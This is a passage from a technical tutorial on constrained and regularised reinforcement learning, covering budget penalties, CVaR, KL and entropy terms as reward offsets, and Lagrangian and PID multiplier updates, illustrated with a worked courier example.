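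The basic scheme leaves the reward unchanged while the accumulated cost is within budget. When the accumulated cost first exceeds the budget, the scheme subtracts $\lambda$ times that cost from the reward, and afterwards it subtracts $\lambda$ times each new cost. Dividing each penalty by $\gamma^t$ cancels the discounting, so an episode with total cost $D$ has its return reduced by exactly $\lambda D$ if $D$ exceeds the budget, and by nothing otherwise. At $\lambda=0$ this is the original task. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the agent does not exceed the budget in any episode.

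Finite penalties are enough to satisfy a limit on the chance of exceeding the budget. Let $\Psi^*$ be the best return without any limit and $\overline\Psi$ the best return among policies that never exceed the budget. A policy of the second kind pays no penalty, so the best policy under the modified reward must do at least as well as $\overline\Psi$ after its own penalties. Its reward before penalties is at most $\Psi^*$, so its expected penalty is at most $\Psi^*-\overline\Psi$. Each episode over budget costs at least $\lambda c_{\max}$, which gives

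$$\Pr(D>c_{\max})\ \le\ \frac{\Psi^*-\overline\Psi}{\lambda\,c_{\max}}.$$

Any $\lambda\ge(\Psi^*-\overline\Psi)/(\alpha c_{\max})$ keeps this probability at or below $\alpha$. Jiang and colleagues give a similar bound for the ordinary limit on average cost.

These bounds guarantee that the agent respects the limit, but the resulting policy may be too cautious. Over a four-step day without discounting, the courier earns 40 if it always drives fast and 32 if it keeps damage to 2. With $\alpha=0.05$ the formula gives $\lambda\ge 8/(0.05\times 2)=80$, although any $\lambda$ above 2 stops the courier from exceeding the budget, and in both cases it earns 32. The best policy that uses the 5% allowance drives fast all day on one day in twenty and earns 32.4 on average.

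Jiang and colleagues obtain an exact equivalence by giving every episode that exceeds the budget the same penalty, however large the excess. The optimal policy for a given $\lambda$ then also solves the problem with a limit on the chance of exceeding the budget, for some $\alpha$ that depends on $\lambda$. The designer chooses the penalty and learns afterwards which risk level it enforces. The courier exceeds the budget every day if the penalty is below 8 per day, and never if it is above 8. Exceeding it on 5% of days is optimal only when the penalty is exactly 8, where the courier is indifferent.

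With the larger state, the agent must keep track of its accumulated cost in use as well as in training, and it has many more states to learn about. Some such memory is unavoidable for a worst-case limit because, as Jiang and colleagues note, no policy that ignores the past is optimal in general. For example, a courier with one unit of budget left should drive differently from one with none.

### Tail risk

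A limit on the chance of a bad day ignores how bad the day is. The usual measure that takes this into account is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst fraction $q$ of cases. For a loss $Z$ it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(Z)=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The expression for CVaR has the same form as the one that set the quantilizer's cap, because a quantilizer's expected reward is the average over the best fraction $q$ of its base distribution, and CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction.

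For a fixed threshold $t$, the only part of the CVaR formula that depends on the policy is the expected excess over $t$. Once accumulated cost is part of the state, this expectation is a weighted sum like the others, and its multiplier becomes a penalty per unit of excess. The threshold still has to vary, so one solves the problem for many values of $t$ and keeps the best solution. Jiang and colleagues include a version that penalises only the excess, but fix $t$ at the budget. Their "CVaR constraint" limits the expected excess over the budget, which is related to CVaR but does not control the average of the worst cases in the same way.

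Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, avoid the larger state by applying CVaR to single steps instead of whole episodes. They look at the distribution of rewards under the occupancy measure and constrain the average of its worst fraction $q$. For a fixed $t$, this replaces the reward $r(s,a)$ with

$$r'(s,a,t)=t-\frac1q\max\big(t-r(s,a),\,0\big),$$

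so an existing algorithm can train the agent on $r'$ while an outer loop adjusts $t$. For each fixed $t$, strong duality holds if the problem is strictly feasible. For the whole problem, Lee and colleagues need strict feasibility at every $t$ in a region around the best one. They report that earlier work with risk measures on the whole return had not established any such exact link between the constrained problem and its version with multipliers.

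The per-step version protects against costly individual steps but can miss a single disastrous day. The courier that tosses its coin once a day and the one that tosses it at every step have the same occupancy measure, so any per-step risk measure gives them the same value, even though the first does four units of damage on a quarter of its days. Protecting against such days requires including the accumulated cost in the state.

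## How an entropy or KL penalty becomes a change in the reward

A limit on damage changes the reward through a multiplier that someone first has to find. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty is already in the objective, and the designer chooses its temperature, so anyone who knows the policy can calculate the reward offset directly. The offset changes whenever the policy does.

### The offset of a KL term

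Take the objective with a KL penalty, write out the divergence, and use the fact that $\rho^\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)=\rho^\pi(s,a)$:

$$J(\pi)-\alpha\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)=\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\Big[r(s,a)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big].$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary return with a modified reward. The reward offset is minus the temperature times the log ratio of policy to reference. De Cooman and Suykens obtain the same offset by adding the KL term to the occupancy problem. It is negative for actions the policy takes more often than the reference does, and positive for those it takes less often. At a temperature of 1, doubling an action's probability lowers its reward by $\log 2\approx 0.69$ each time the agent takes it.

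For an entropy bonus, where the reference is uniform, the offset is $-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$, up to a constant. This term is zero for an action the agent is certain to take and grows as the action becomes less likely.

Because the offset contains the policy, a small change in the policy might seem to affect the objective twice, once through the time spent on each action and once through the offset itself. The second effect cancels. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, show this by differentiating the KL term with respect to a single entry of the occupancy measure:

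$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\rho(s,a)}\sum_{s',a'}\rho(s',a')\log\frac{\pi(a'\mid s')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'\mid s')}=\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+1-\sum_b\frac{\rho(s,b)}{\rho(s)}=\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

The extra terms are $1$ and $-1$, because the action probabilities in a state sum to one.

Neu and colleagues also prove that the KL term is convex in the occupancy measure, because the gap between the term and its tangent at any other measure is an average KL divergence, which is never negative. The occupancy problem with a KL penalty is therefore convex, and strong duality still holds. They work with long-run average rewards, but their results carry over to the discounted measures used here.

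### The soft Bellman equation

Let $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, given the values $v$ of the states that may follow. In each state, the agent chooses its action probabilities to maximise the average of $Q$ minus the KL penalty. Define

$$Z(s)=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha},\qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{Z(s)}.$$

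Solving the second definition for $Q$ and substituting it into the agent's objective gives

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big]=\alpha\log Z(s)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only if $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy reweighted by exponentiated action values, and the value of the state is $\alpha\log Z(s)$:

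$$v(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')}{\alpha}\Big).$$

This is the soft Bellman equation, which replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smooth function. As the temperature falls to zero, the function approaches the maximum value among the actions that the reference policy sometimes takes. As the temperature rises, it approaches the average action value under the reference policy.

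Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, extend this construction beyond entropy and KL terms. They subtract a function $\Omega$ of the action probabilities from the ordinary Bellman update in each state. *A Convergence Result for Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (2019) summarises their conditions, which are that $\Omega$ is differentiable and strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere). The value of the best choice in a state is then

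$$\Omega^*(Q)=\max_{\pi}\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a)Q(a)-\Omega(\pi)\Big\},$$

which is the convex conjugate, or Legendre–Fenchel transform, of $\Omega$. Its gradient with respect to $Q$ is the best policy. For the KL penalty, $\Omega^*$ is $\alpha\log Z$ and its gradient is the reweighted reference.

Each application of the regularised update shrinks the distance between any two value functions by at least the factor $\gamma$, so repeating it converges to a single solution. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the optimal policy is also unique, because a strongly convex penalty prevents two different sets of action probabilities from both being optimal. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) applies the framework to agents that observe only part of the state.

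### The courier without a damage limit

Suppose the courier has no damage limit, its reference policy drives fast 10% of the time, and the temperature is $4/\log 3$, or about 3.64. The courier has only one state, so both actions lead to the same future, and their values differ by the reward gap of 4. The reference odds of driving fast are 1 to 9. Reweighting multiplies them by $e^{4/3.64}=3$, which makes the odds 1 to 3, so the courier drives fast 25% of the time.

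The divergence from the reference is

$$0.25\log\frac{0.25}{0.10}+0.75\log\frac{0.75}{0.90}=0.229-0.137=0.092$$

nats, the unit of divergence with natural logarithms. The offsets are $-3.64\log 2.5=-3.34$ for driving fast and $-3.64\log 0.833=+0.66$ for driving slowly. Both actions are then worth 6.66. The courier's return under the original reward is 7, and the missing 0.34 is the temperature times the divergence.

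The two offsets differ by 4, which is also the multiplier on damage. An optimal agent randomises only between actions of equal value, so anything that makes the courier randomise must cancel the reward gap of 4. The damage limit did this with offsets of −4 and 0, the cap on fast driving with −3 and +1, and the KL penalty does it with −3.34 and +0.66. In a process with one state, these pairs of offsets differ only by a potential-based reward.

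Nor does the difference between the offsets reveal how strongly the penalty holds the courier back. It is 4 at every temperature:

| Temperature | Probability of driving fast | KL divergence (nats) | Offset for fast | Offset for slow | Value of both actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.58 | −2.15 | +1.85 | 7.85 |
| 3.64 | 0.25 | 0.092 | −3.34 | +0.66 | 6.66 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.009 | −3.52 | +0.48 | 6.48 |

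At a temperature of 1, the courier earns 9.43 under the original reward, 0.57 less than the 10 it would earn without a penalty. At 0.5, it loses only 0.012. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that this pattern holds in general. Geist and colleagues bound the error from a regulariser by a multiple of the temperature, but the error from an entropy bonus shrinks roughly like $e^{-\Delta/\alpha}$ for some positive constant $\Delta$, which for the courier is the reward gap of 4. A designer who wants entropy only for exploration can therefore keep the bonus and make its effect on the final policy very small by lowering the temperature.

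### Offsets that move and offsets held fixed

The courier has exactly one best policy as long as the offsets change with the policy. By the identity that led to the soft Bellman equation, a courier that drives fast with probability $p$ scores 6.66 minus 3.64 times the KL divergence from its policy to the optimal one, which drives fast with probability 0.25. The score is therefore 6.66 at $p=0.25$ and lower at any other $p$. A courier that always drives fast has an offset of $-3.64\log 10=-8.38$ for that action and scores 1.62.

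If we now freeze the offsets at −3.34 and +0.66, always driving fast earns $10-3.34=6.66$, always driving slowly also earns 6.66, and so does every mixture. The penalty that singled out 25% disappears, because it came from the offsets changing with the policy.

The same happens in a process with many states. Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

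The right-hand side is a potential-based reward with potential $\Phi=-v$. The frozen offsets have cancelled the original reward completely, and the remaining reward cannot rank policies because every policy that takes only actions the reference allows has the same return, $(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)v(s)$.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe this tie as an indifference condition from game theory. They treat the offsets as the moves of an imagined opponent who changes the reward, which is also relevant to how far a penalty protects against a wrong reward. To check the condition, they trained an agent on a small grid with a reward of 5 for reaching a pill and −1 for stepping into water. Next to the goal, the offset lowered the reward for moving towards the pill and raised it for moving towards the water. Under the optimal policy,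 all the actions in any given state had equal value once the offset was included. Under a non-optimal policy the values differed, so an engineer can use the condition to test whether training has reached the optimum.

A KL penalty with a finite temperature never pushes an action's probability to zero if the reference policy gives that action nonzero probability. Other regularisers can, and then only the actions that the agent still uses are tied. One example is the Tsallis entropy, which for the courier can take the form $p(1-p)$. With a bonus of $\tau p(1-p)$, the best policy is $p=\tfrac12+2/\tau$ for any $\tau$ above 4, and at $\tau=4$ or below the courier always drives fast. At $\tau=2$ the offsets are 0 for fast and +2 for slow, so driving fast is worth 10 and driving slowly 8. If these offsets were frozen, the only best policy would be the right one, which is to always drive fast.

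### The gradient rule

Penalties and limits are both cases of one rule. Let $F$ be any smooth concave function of the occupancy measure, and let the agent maximise $\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)r(s,a)+F(\rho)$. A measure $\rho^*$ is optimal exactly when it maximises an ordinary return with the reward

$$r(s,a)+\frac{\partial F}{\partial\rho(s,a)}(\rho^*).$$

The reward offset is thus the gradient of $F$ at the current measure. The condition is necessary because if some other measure $\rho$ had a higher return under this reward, moving a small step from $\rho^*$ towards $\rho$ would raise the original objective, so $\rho^*$ would not be optimal. It is also sufficient because a concave function lies on or below its tangent at $\rho^*$, so if no measure has a higher value than $\rho^*$ on the tangent, none has a higher value on the function itself.

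For a KL penalty, $F$ is minus the temperature times the average divergence, and its gradient is the offset derived above. For a cost with a fixed multiplier, $F(\rho)=\lambda b-\lambda\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)c(s,a)$, and the gradient is $-\lambda c(s,a)$. This gradient does not depend on $\rho$, so the damage penalty stays at 4 however the courier drives. When $F$ is curved, its gradient changes with the policy.

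The second half of the rule depends on $F$ being concave. Suppose a designer wants a predictable courier and penalises its entropy. The offset is then $+\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is zero for an action the courier always takes and minus infinity for one it never takes. Always driving slowly is therefore the best policy under its own offsets at any temperature, so it satisfies the gradient condition. But it earns only 6, while always driving fast earns 10 and also has zero entropy.

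### What is left in the objective

The average of the offsets over the occupancy measure is $\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,\partial F/\partial\rho(s,a)$. This can differ from $F(\rho)$, and any difference must appear elsewhere in the objective. For the damage limit, the difference is the constant $\lambda b$.

For the KL term it is zero. If every entry of $\rho$ doubles, the action probabilities stay the same, so every log ratio stays the same and the term exactly doubles. A function that scales in this way equals the weighted sum of its own partial derivatives. The value problem therefore keeps its objective, and only its inequalities change:

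$$\begin{aligned}\min_v\quad &(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)v(s)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & v(s)\ \ge\ \alpha\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\quad\text{for all } s.\end{aligned}$$

This follows from attaching $v(s)$ to the flow equations as before and maximising the Lagrangian, first over the action probabilities and then over the time spent in each state. The first maximisation replaces the action values with their soft maximum. The second is finite only if that soft maximum never exceeds $v(s)$. Neu and colleagues prove the average-reward version. They credit Ziebart (2010) and Rawlik and colleagues (2012) with an earlier, similar duality for episodic tasks in which the state includes the time step.

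An entropy bonus on visits, $F(\rho)=-\alpha\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\log\rho(s,a)$, rewards the agent for spreading its time over states and actions. The offset to the reward is $-\alpha\log\rho(s,a)-\alpha$. At a temperature of 1, this raises the reward by 3.6 for a pair that takes up 1% of the agent's time and lowers it by 0.31 for a pair that takes up half. Doubling every entry of $\rho$ also changes the logarithms, so the bonus does not double. The average of the offsets under $\rho$ is $F(\rho)-\alpha$.

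In the value problem, the inequalities disappear and the objective gains a term:

$$\min_v\ (1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)v(s)+\alpha\log\sum_{s,a}\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-v(s)}{\alpha}\Big).$$

If $v$ is the value function of the modified reward at the optimum, the second term equals $\alpha$, the amount that the offsets leave out. The sum inside the logarithm runs over every state, so the states don't have separate equations as they did with the KL penalty. The offset in one state depends on how often the agent visits it, which depends on what the agent does in all the other states.

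If the regulariser is instead a KL divergence from a reference occupancy measure, each exponential in the sum is weighted by $\rho_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$. Relative Entropy Policy Search, which Peters and colleagues proposed in 2010, uses this regulariser. The sum is then an average over the reference measure, so one can estimate it from recorded behaviour. Brekelmans and colleagues write the general case with the convex conjugate of the regulariser as the second term, and point out that Nachum and Dai use objectives of this form. The equations an algorithm has to solve therefore depend on whether it penalises the policy or the visits, even though both offsets are log ratios.

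### Convex decision processes

Some tasks have no original reward, only a function of the occupancy measure. For example, an agent may have to explore as evenly as possible, or imitate an expert by matching its occupancy measure. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, study the general problem of minimising a convex function $f(\rho)$, which they call a convex Markov decision process. Their examples include constrained processes, imitation and pure exploration.

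We can write $f$ through its conjugate, as $f(\rho)=\max_\lambda\{\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\rho(s,a)-f^*(\lambda)\}$. This turns the task into a game between two players. A cost player chooses $\lambda$, and the agent then faces an ordinary task with the reward $-\lambda$. The best $\lambda$ against a given measure $\rho$ is the gradient of $f$ at $\rho$, which agrees with the gradient rule. If an agent imitates an expert by minimising the squared distance between their measures, its reward for a state-action pair is proportional to the expert's share of time on that pair minus the agent's own.

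Despite the paper's title, Zahavy and colleagues prove that a fixed reward is not enough in general. Any fixed reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, but if $f$ is the negative entropy, there may be no deterministic policy that minimises it. A fixed reward would then have at least one optimal policy that does not minimise $f$. Knowing the optimal $\lambda$ does not solve this, for the same reason that the courier's frozen offsets did not single out a policy.

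Their solution is to keep changing the reward. In each round, the cost player sets the reward to minus the gradient of $f$ at the average of all earlier occupancy measures, and the agent trains on that reward. If both players learn well enough, the average occupancy measure converges to an optimum, and its error after $K$ rounds is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{K}$.

For example, suppose the courier, under the same KL penalty, has driven fast throughout one round and slowly throughout another, so its average probability of driving fast is 1/2. At that average, the modified rewards are 4.14 for fast and 8.14 for slow, so the courier drives slowly in the third round. The average falls to 1/3, where fast is worth 5.62 and slow 7.09, so it drives slowly again. The average is now 1/4, and both actions are worth 6.66. The right policy is this average, which the courier did not use in any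 single round but can follow by choosing one of the four rounds' policies at random.

The convergence guarantee assumes that the gradients are bounded. Entropy and KL terms break this assumption where a probability reaches zero, which is why the example started from an average of 1/2. The guarantee also assumes that the average occupancy can be measured, but Zahavy and colleagues note that in practice the cost player must estimate it from samples, which their rates do not account for. For a non-convex function, their method gives only upper and lower bounds on the best value. This applies to DIAYN, which trains a set of skills to differ from one another, because it maximises a convex function instead of minimising it.

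### Fixed temperature or fixed divergence

A designer can also limit the divergence instead of penalising it:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_s\rho^\pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

Moving the limit into the objective with a multiplier $\alpha$, which is the temperature, gives the KL penalty again, plus the constant $\alpha\varepsilon$. For any $\varepsilon$ above zero, the reference policy satisfies the limit strictly, so the duality gap is zero. The KL limit is an example of the convex constraints that Zahavy and colleagues add to their framework.

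For the courier, a limit of 0.092 nats has a multiplier of 3.64. The penalised objective is 6.66. Adding the constant, $3.64\times 0.092\approx 0.34$, gives 7, the courier's actual return. Raising the limit by 0.001 nats increases the return by about 0.0036.

The penalty and the limit give the same policy here but respond differently when the task changes. Suppose the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, so the gap between fast and slow is 40. With the temperature fixed at 3.64, reweighting multiplies the reference odds by $3^{10}$, and the courier drives fast more than 99.9% of the time. With the limit fixed at 0.092 nats, it still drives fast 25% of the time, and the multiplier rises to 36.4. The temperature is the penalty per nat of divergence, so fixing it lets the amount of divergence vary, whereas fixing that amount with a limit means training has to find the temperature.

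At its extremes, the KL limit behaves like the constraints of the previous section, except that no finite multiplier is optimal when $\varepsilon$ is zero. If $\varepsilon$ is above $\log 10\approx 2.30$ nats, the courier can always drive fast without breaking the limit, so the multiplier is zero. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, only the reference policy is allowed, and it earns 6.4. Because the KL limit is curved, the optimal value of the penalised problem plus its constant approaches 6.4 only as the temperature goes to infinity. A damage limit of zero still had finite optimal multipliers because that problem was linear.

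### A reference that moves

Many training algorithms keep each update small by using the agent's own previous policy as the reference. One of them is Trust-Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), by Schulman and colleagues, which limits the divergence. Neu and colleagues analyse the version with a penalty, and say that the two differ only in the learning rate, which is one over the temperature. That holds for each single update, but a constant limit does not correspond to a constant temperature over a whole run. If the courier's reference moves to 25% after the first update, the next update under a limit of 0.092 nats takes it to 45%, with a temperature of about 4.5. A constant temperature of 3.64 would have taken it to 50%.

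With a moving reference, the penalty slows learning but does not change the policy the agent converges to. At a temperature of 3.64, each update triples the courier's odds of driving fast, so the probability rises from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, then continues towards 100%. Neu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of TRPO converges to the policy that is optimal without any penalty.

They also compared several schemes on a grid where larger rewards lay further from the start, with 500 iterations of 500 samples each. The best methods sometimes found the path to the largest reward at intermediate temperatures. The scheme that used a uniform reference and kept both the reference and the temperature fixed never found the optimal policy. They conclude that fixing both is a bad choice, which is true if the aim is to maximise the original reward. If the aim is to keep the agent near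 trusted behaviour, the reference has to stay fixed, even though this loses some of the original reward.

Neu and colleagues also show how an implementation can lose the equivalence. The offset is part of the modified reward, so it has to count in the values of later states as well as in the current choice. Mnih and colleagues' A3C algorithm adds the entropy bonus at the current state but uses action values that leave out future bonuses. Its objective therefore changes from one update to the next and is not convex in the policy or in the occupancy measure. Neu and colleagues believe, but do not prove, that A3C fails to converge for this reason, and they recommend differentiating the full regularised objective instead.

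## Training the reward offsets during learning

One line of algebra gives the courier's multiplier of 4 because the courier's rewards and damage are known. Nobody can write down the occupancy problem for a walking robot, so the multiplier has to be learned by trial and error, alongside the policy.

### The basic update

Start with any multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, often zero, and repeat these steps:

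1. Improve the policy on the modified reward $r-\lambda c$.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost $C$.
3. Compare the cost with the limit $b$ and set $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C-b)\big)$.

The step size $\eta$ controls how far the multiplier moves in each round. The multiplier, and so the penalty for damage, rises when the agent does more damage than the limit allows and falls when it does less. When the limit is slack, the floor at zero keeps the multiplier from becoming negative. Without the floor, the modified reward would end up rewarding a courier that could never reach its damage limit for breaking parcels. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) uses exactly this rule, with the cost of the latest episode as $C$.

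The rule is gradient descent on the dual function, which is the highest value of the Lagrangian at each multiplier:

$$D(\lambda)=\max_\pi\big\{J(\pi)+\lambda\,(b-C(\pi))\big\}.$$

Let $\pi_\lambda$ be a policy that attains this maximum. At another multiplier $\lambda'$ the same policy is still available, so

$$D(\lambda')\ \ge\ J(\pi_\lambda)+\lambda'\,(b-C(\pi_\lambda))\ =\ D(\lambda)+(\lambda'-\lambda)\,(b-C(\pi_\lambda)).$$

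The right-hand side is a straight line that touches $D$ at $\lambda$ and never rises above it, so its slope, $b-C(\pi_\lambda)$, is the slope of $D$ there. (Where $D$ has a kink, several lines touch it, and each best policy gives one of them.) The third step of the procedure subtracts $\eta(b-C)$ from the multiplier, so it is a step downhill on $D$. The agent therefore only has to measure its own cost, not calculate how its policy would change with the multiplier. Authors who write the task as minimising a loss call the same step dual ascent.

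The multiplier $\lambda$ has to be updated in small steps. With the policy held fixed, the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so the exact best multiplier is zero if the policy is under the limit and as large as possible if it is over. Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this response "bang-bang" and point out that an entropy bonus on the policy does not prevent it, because the objective is still linear in $\lambda$. They replace the linear objective with one whose best multiplier lies between the extremes, and find that multiplier by search. In all six of their test settings, the agent kept its average cost within budget.

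### The courier's multiplier, round by round

Suppose the courier starts with a multiplier of 0 and a step size of 1. In each round it takes the action worth more under the modified reward, and it drives slowly if the two are worth the same.

| Round | Multiplier | Value of fast | Value of slow | Action | Damage minus limit | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | fast | +0.75 | 0.75 |
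| 2 | 0.75 | 9.25 | 6 | fast | +0.75 | 1.5 |
| … | … | … | … | fast | +0.75 | … |
| 6 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 6 | fast | +0.75 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6 | slow | −0.25 | 4.25 |
| 8 | 4.25 | 5.75 | 6 | slow | −0.25 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 6 | 6 | slow | −0.25 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 6 | fast | +0.75 | 4.5 |

From round 7 on, the multiplier cycles forever through 4.5, 4.25, 4.0 and 3.75 because the dual function is V-shaped, with a slope of −0.75 to the left of 4 and +0.25 to the right. These slopes don't shrink near the minimum, as a smooth function's would, so the steps don't shrink either.

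Every policy in the cycle is all fast or all slow, and none of them is the best constrained policy, which mixes the two. Yet one round in four is fast, exactly the share that the limit allows. This is no accident. Over a full cycle the multiplier returns to where it started, so its changes sum to zero, and the average damage must equal the limit. More generally, the floor at zero can only raise the multiplier, so after $K$ rounds

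$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}C_k-b\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta K},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the multiplier at the start and $\lambda_K$ the one after round $K$. If the multiplier stays bounded, the average violation over the whole of training shrinks in proportion to $1/K$. After 100 rounds the courier has driven fast in 29 of them and its multiplier is 4.0, so its average damage is 0.29, which is 0.04 over the limit, as the formula gives. The formula is about the average over all rounds. It says nothing about the last policy, and what to do with a policy that keeps cycling is a question for a later section.

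With a smaller step size, the multiplier cycles within a narrower range but takes longer to reach it. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier ends up between 3.975 and 4.05, and the courier drives fast for the first 54 rounds instead of the first six.

### Separate time scales

The argument for the multiplier update assumes that the policy is optimal for the current multiplier. A neural network policy that has taken only a few gradient steps is not yet optimal, so the measured cost partly reflects older multipliers. The classical solution is to change the multiplier much more slowly than the policy.

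*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) turns this into an algorithm, RCPO, that updates three components at different speeds. The critic, a network that estimates the value of states under the modified reward $r-\lambda c$, updates fastest, followed by the actor, which is the policy, and then the multiplier $\lambda$. The step sizes of the actor and the multiplier must shrink over time, each with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, and the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the actor's must go to zero. Under these conditions, and some standard ones on noise and stability, the policy and multiplier converge with probability one to a fixed point. That point satisfies the constraint if every local minimum of the cost does, but it is only a local optimum.

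RCPO also handles constraints that a critic cannot learn directly, such as a limit on the average torque of a robot's motors over an episode. A critic learns a discounted sum by splitting it into the present step and the rest, but this average cannot be split that way. Tessler and colleagues therefore train the actor and critic on a discounted version of the penalty, and update the multiplier using the original constraint, measured on whole episodes. Their proof requires the local minima of the discounted penalty to satisfy the original constraint. This is plausible for torque, because a robot that applies no torque minimises both the discounted penalty and the average torque.

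The method was tested on six simulated robots that had to keep average torque below 25%, and was compared with fixed multipliers of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table gives torque and reward for three of the five settings.

| Robot | No penalty | Multiplier fixed at 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
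| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

The results are good evidence that one fixed multiplier does not carry over between tasks. With the multiplier fixed at 0.1, two robots exceeded the torque limit and the other four stayed far below it, and one of those four earned no reward. RCPO ended close to the limit on five robots, though slightly above it on three of them.

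The results are weaker evidence that a learned multiplier beats a well-chosen fixed one. The fixed values jump from 0.00001 to 0.1, a factor of 10,000, and HalfCheetah's torque falls from 40.8% to 13.9% across that gap, so a value in between might have done well. On Walker2d, the agent with no penalty was already within the limit, so the right multiplier was about zero, but RCPO ended with less than a fifth of that agent's reward. Possibly, early violations drove the multiplier up and the policy never recovered.

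In a separate test, a rover crossed a grid where the shorter paths ran past more rocks. RCPO learned faster and more steadily than optimising the Lagrangian directly from whole episodes, at permitted failure rates of both 1% and 50%.

### Proportional, integral and derivative control

A multiplier that changes slowly eventually leads to good behaviour, but the agent may break the limit many times before the penalty takes full effect. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) raise this objection to the proofs that rely on separate time scales. They borrow their remedy from control engineering, where a controller adjusts an input, such as a heater's power, to hold a measurement at a target.

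In these terms the basic update is an integral controller, because the multiplier is the running sum of past violations. Such a controller tends to overshoot. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. It is then too high and pushes the cost below the limit, which makes the multiplier fall until the cost climbs again. The multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, a pattern Stooke and colleagues found in their training runs.

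A version of the courier that learns gradually shows the mechanism. Let it change its probability $p$ of driving fast at the rate $4-\lambda$, the slope of its modified return, while the multiplier changes at the rate $\eta(p-0.25)$. Differentiating the first rate and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot p=-\eta\,(p-0.25),$$

which is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The courier swings around 25% for ever. Stooke and colleagues build on a general equation of this kind from Platt and Barr (1988), in which the friction comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. The courier's return and damage are both straight lines in $p$, so there is none.

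Adding a term proportional to the current violation supplies the missing friction. If its strength is $\beta$, the equation becomes $\ddot p=-\beta\dot p-\eta(p-0.25)$, and the swings die out. The full controller has a third term for the rate of change. Writing $e_k=C_k-b$ for the violation in round $k$, we can put it as

$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\ K_I\sum_{i\le k}e_i+K_P\,e_k+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1})\Big).$$

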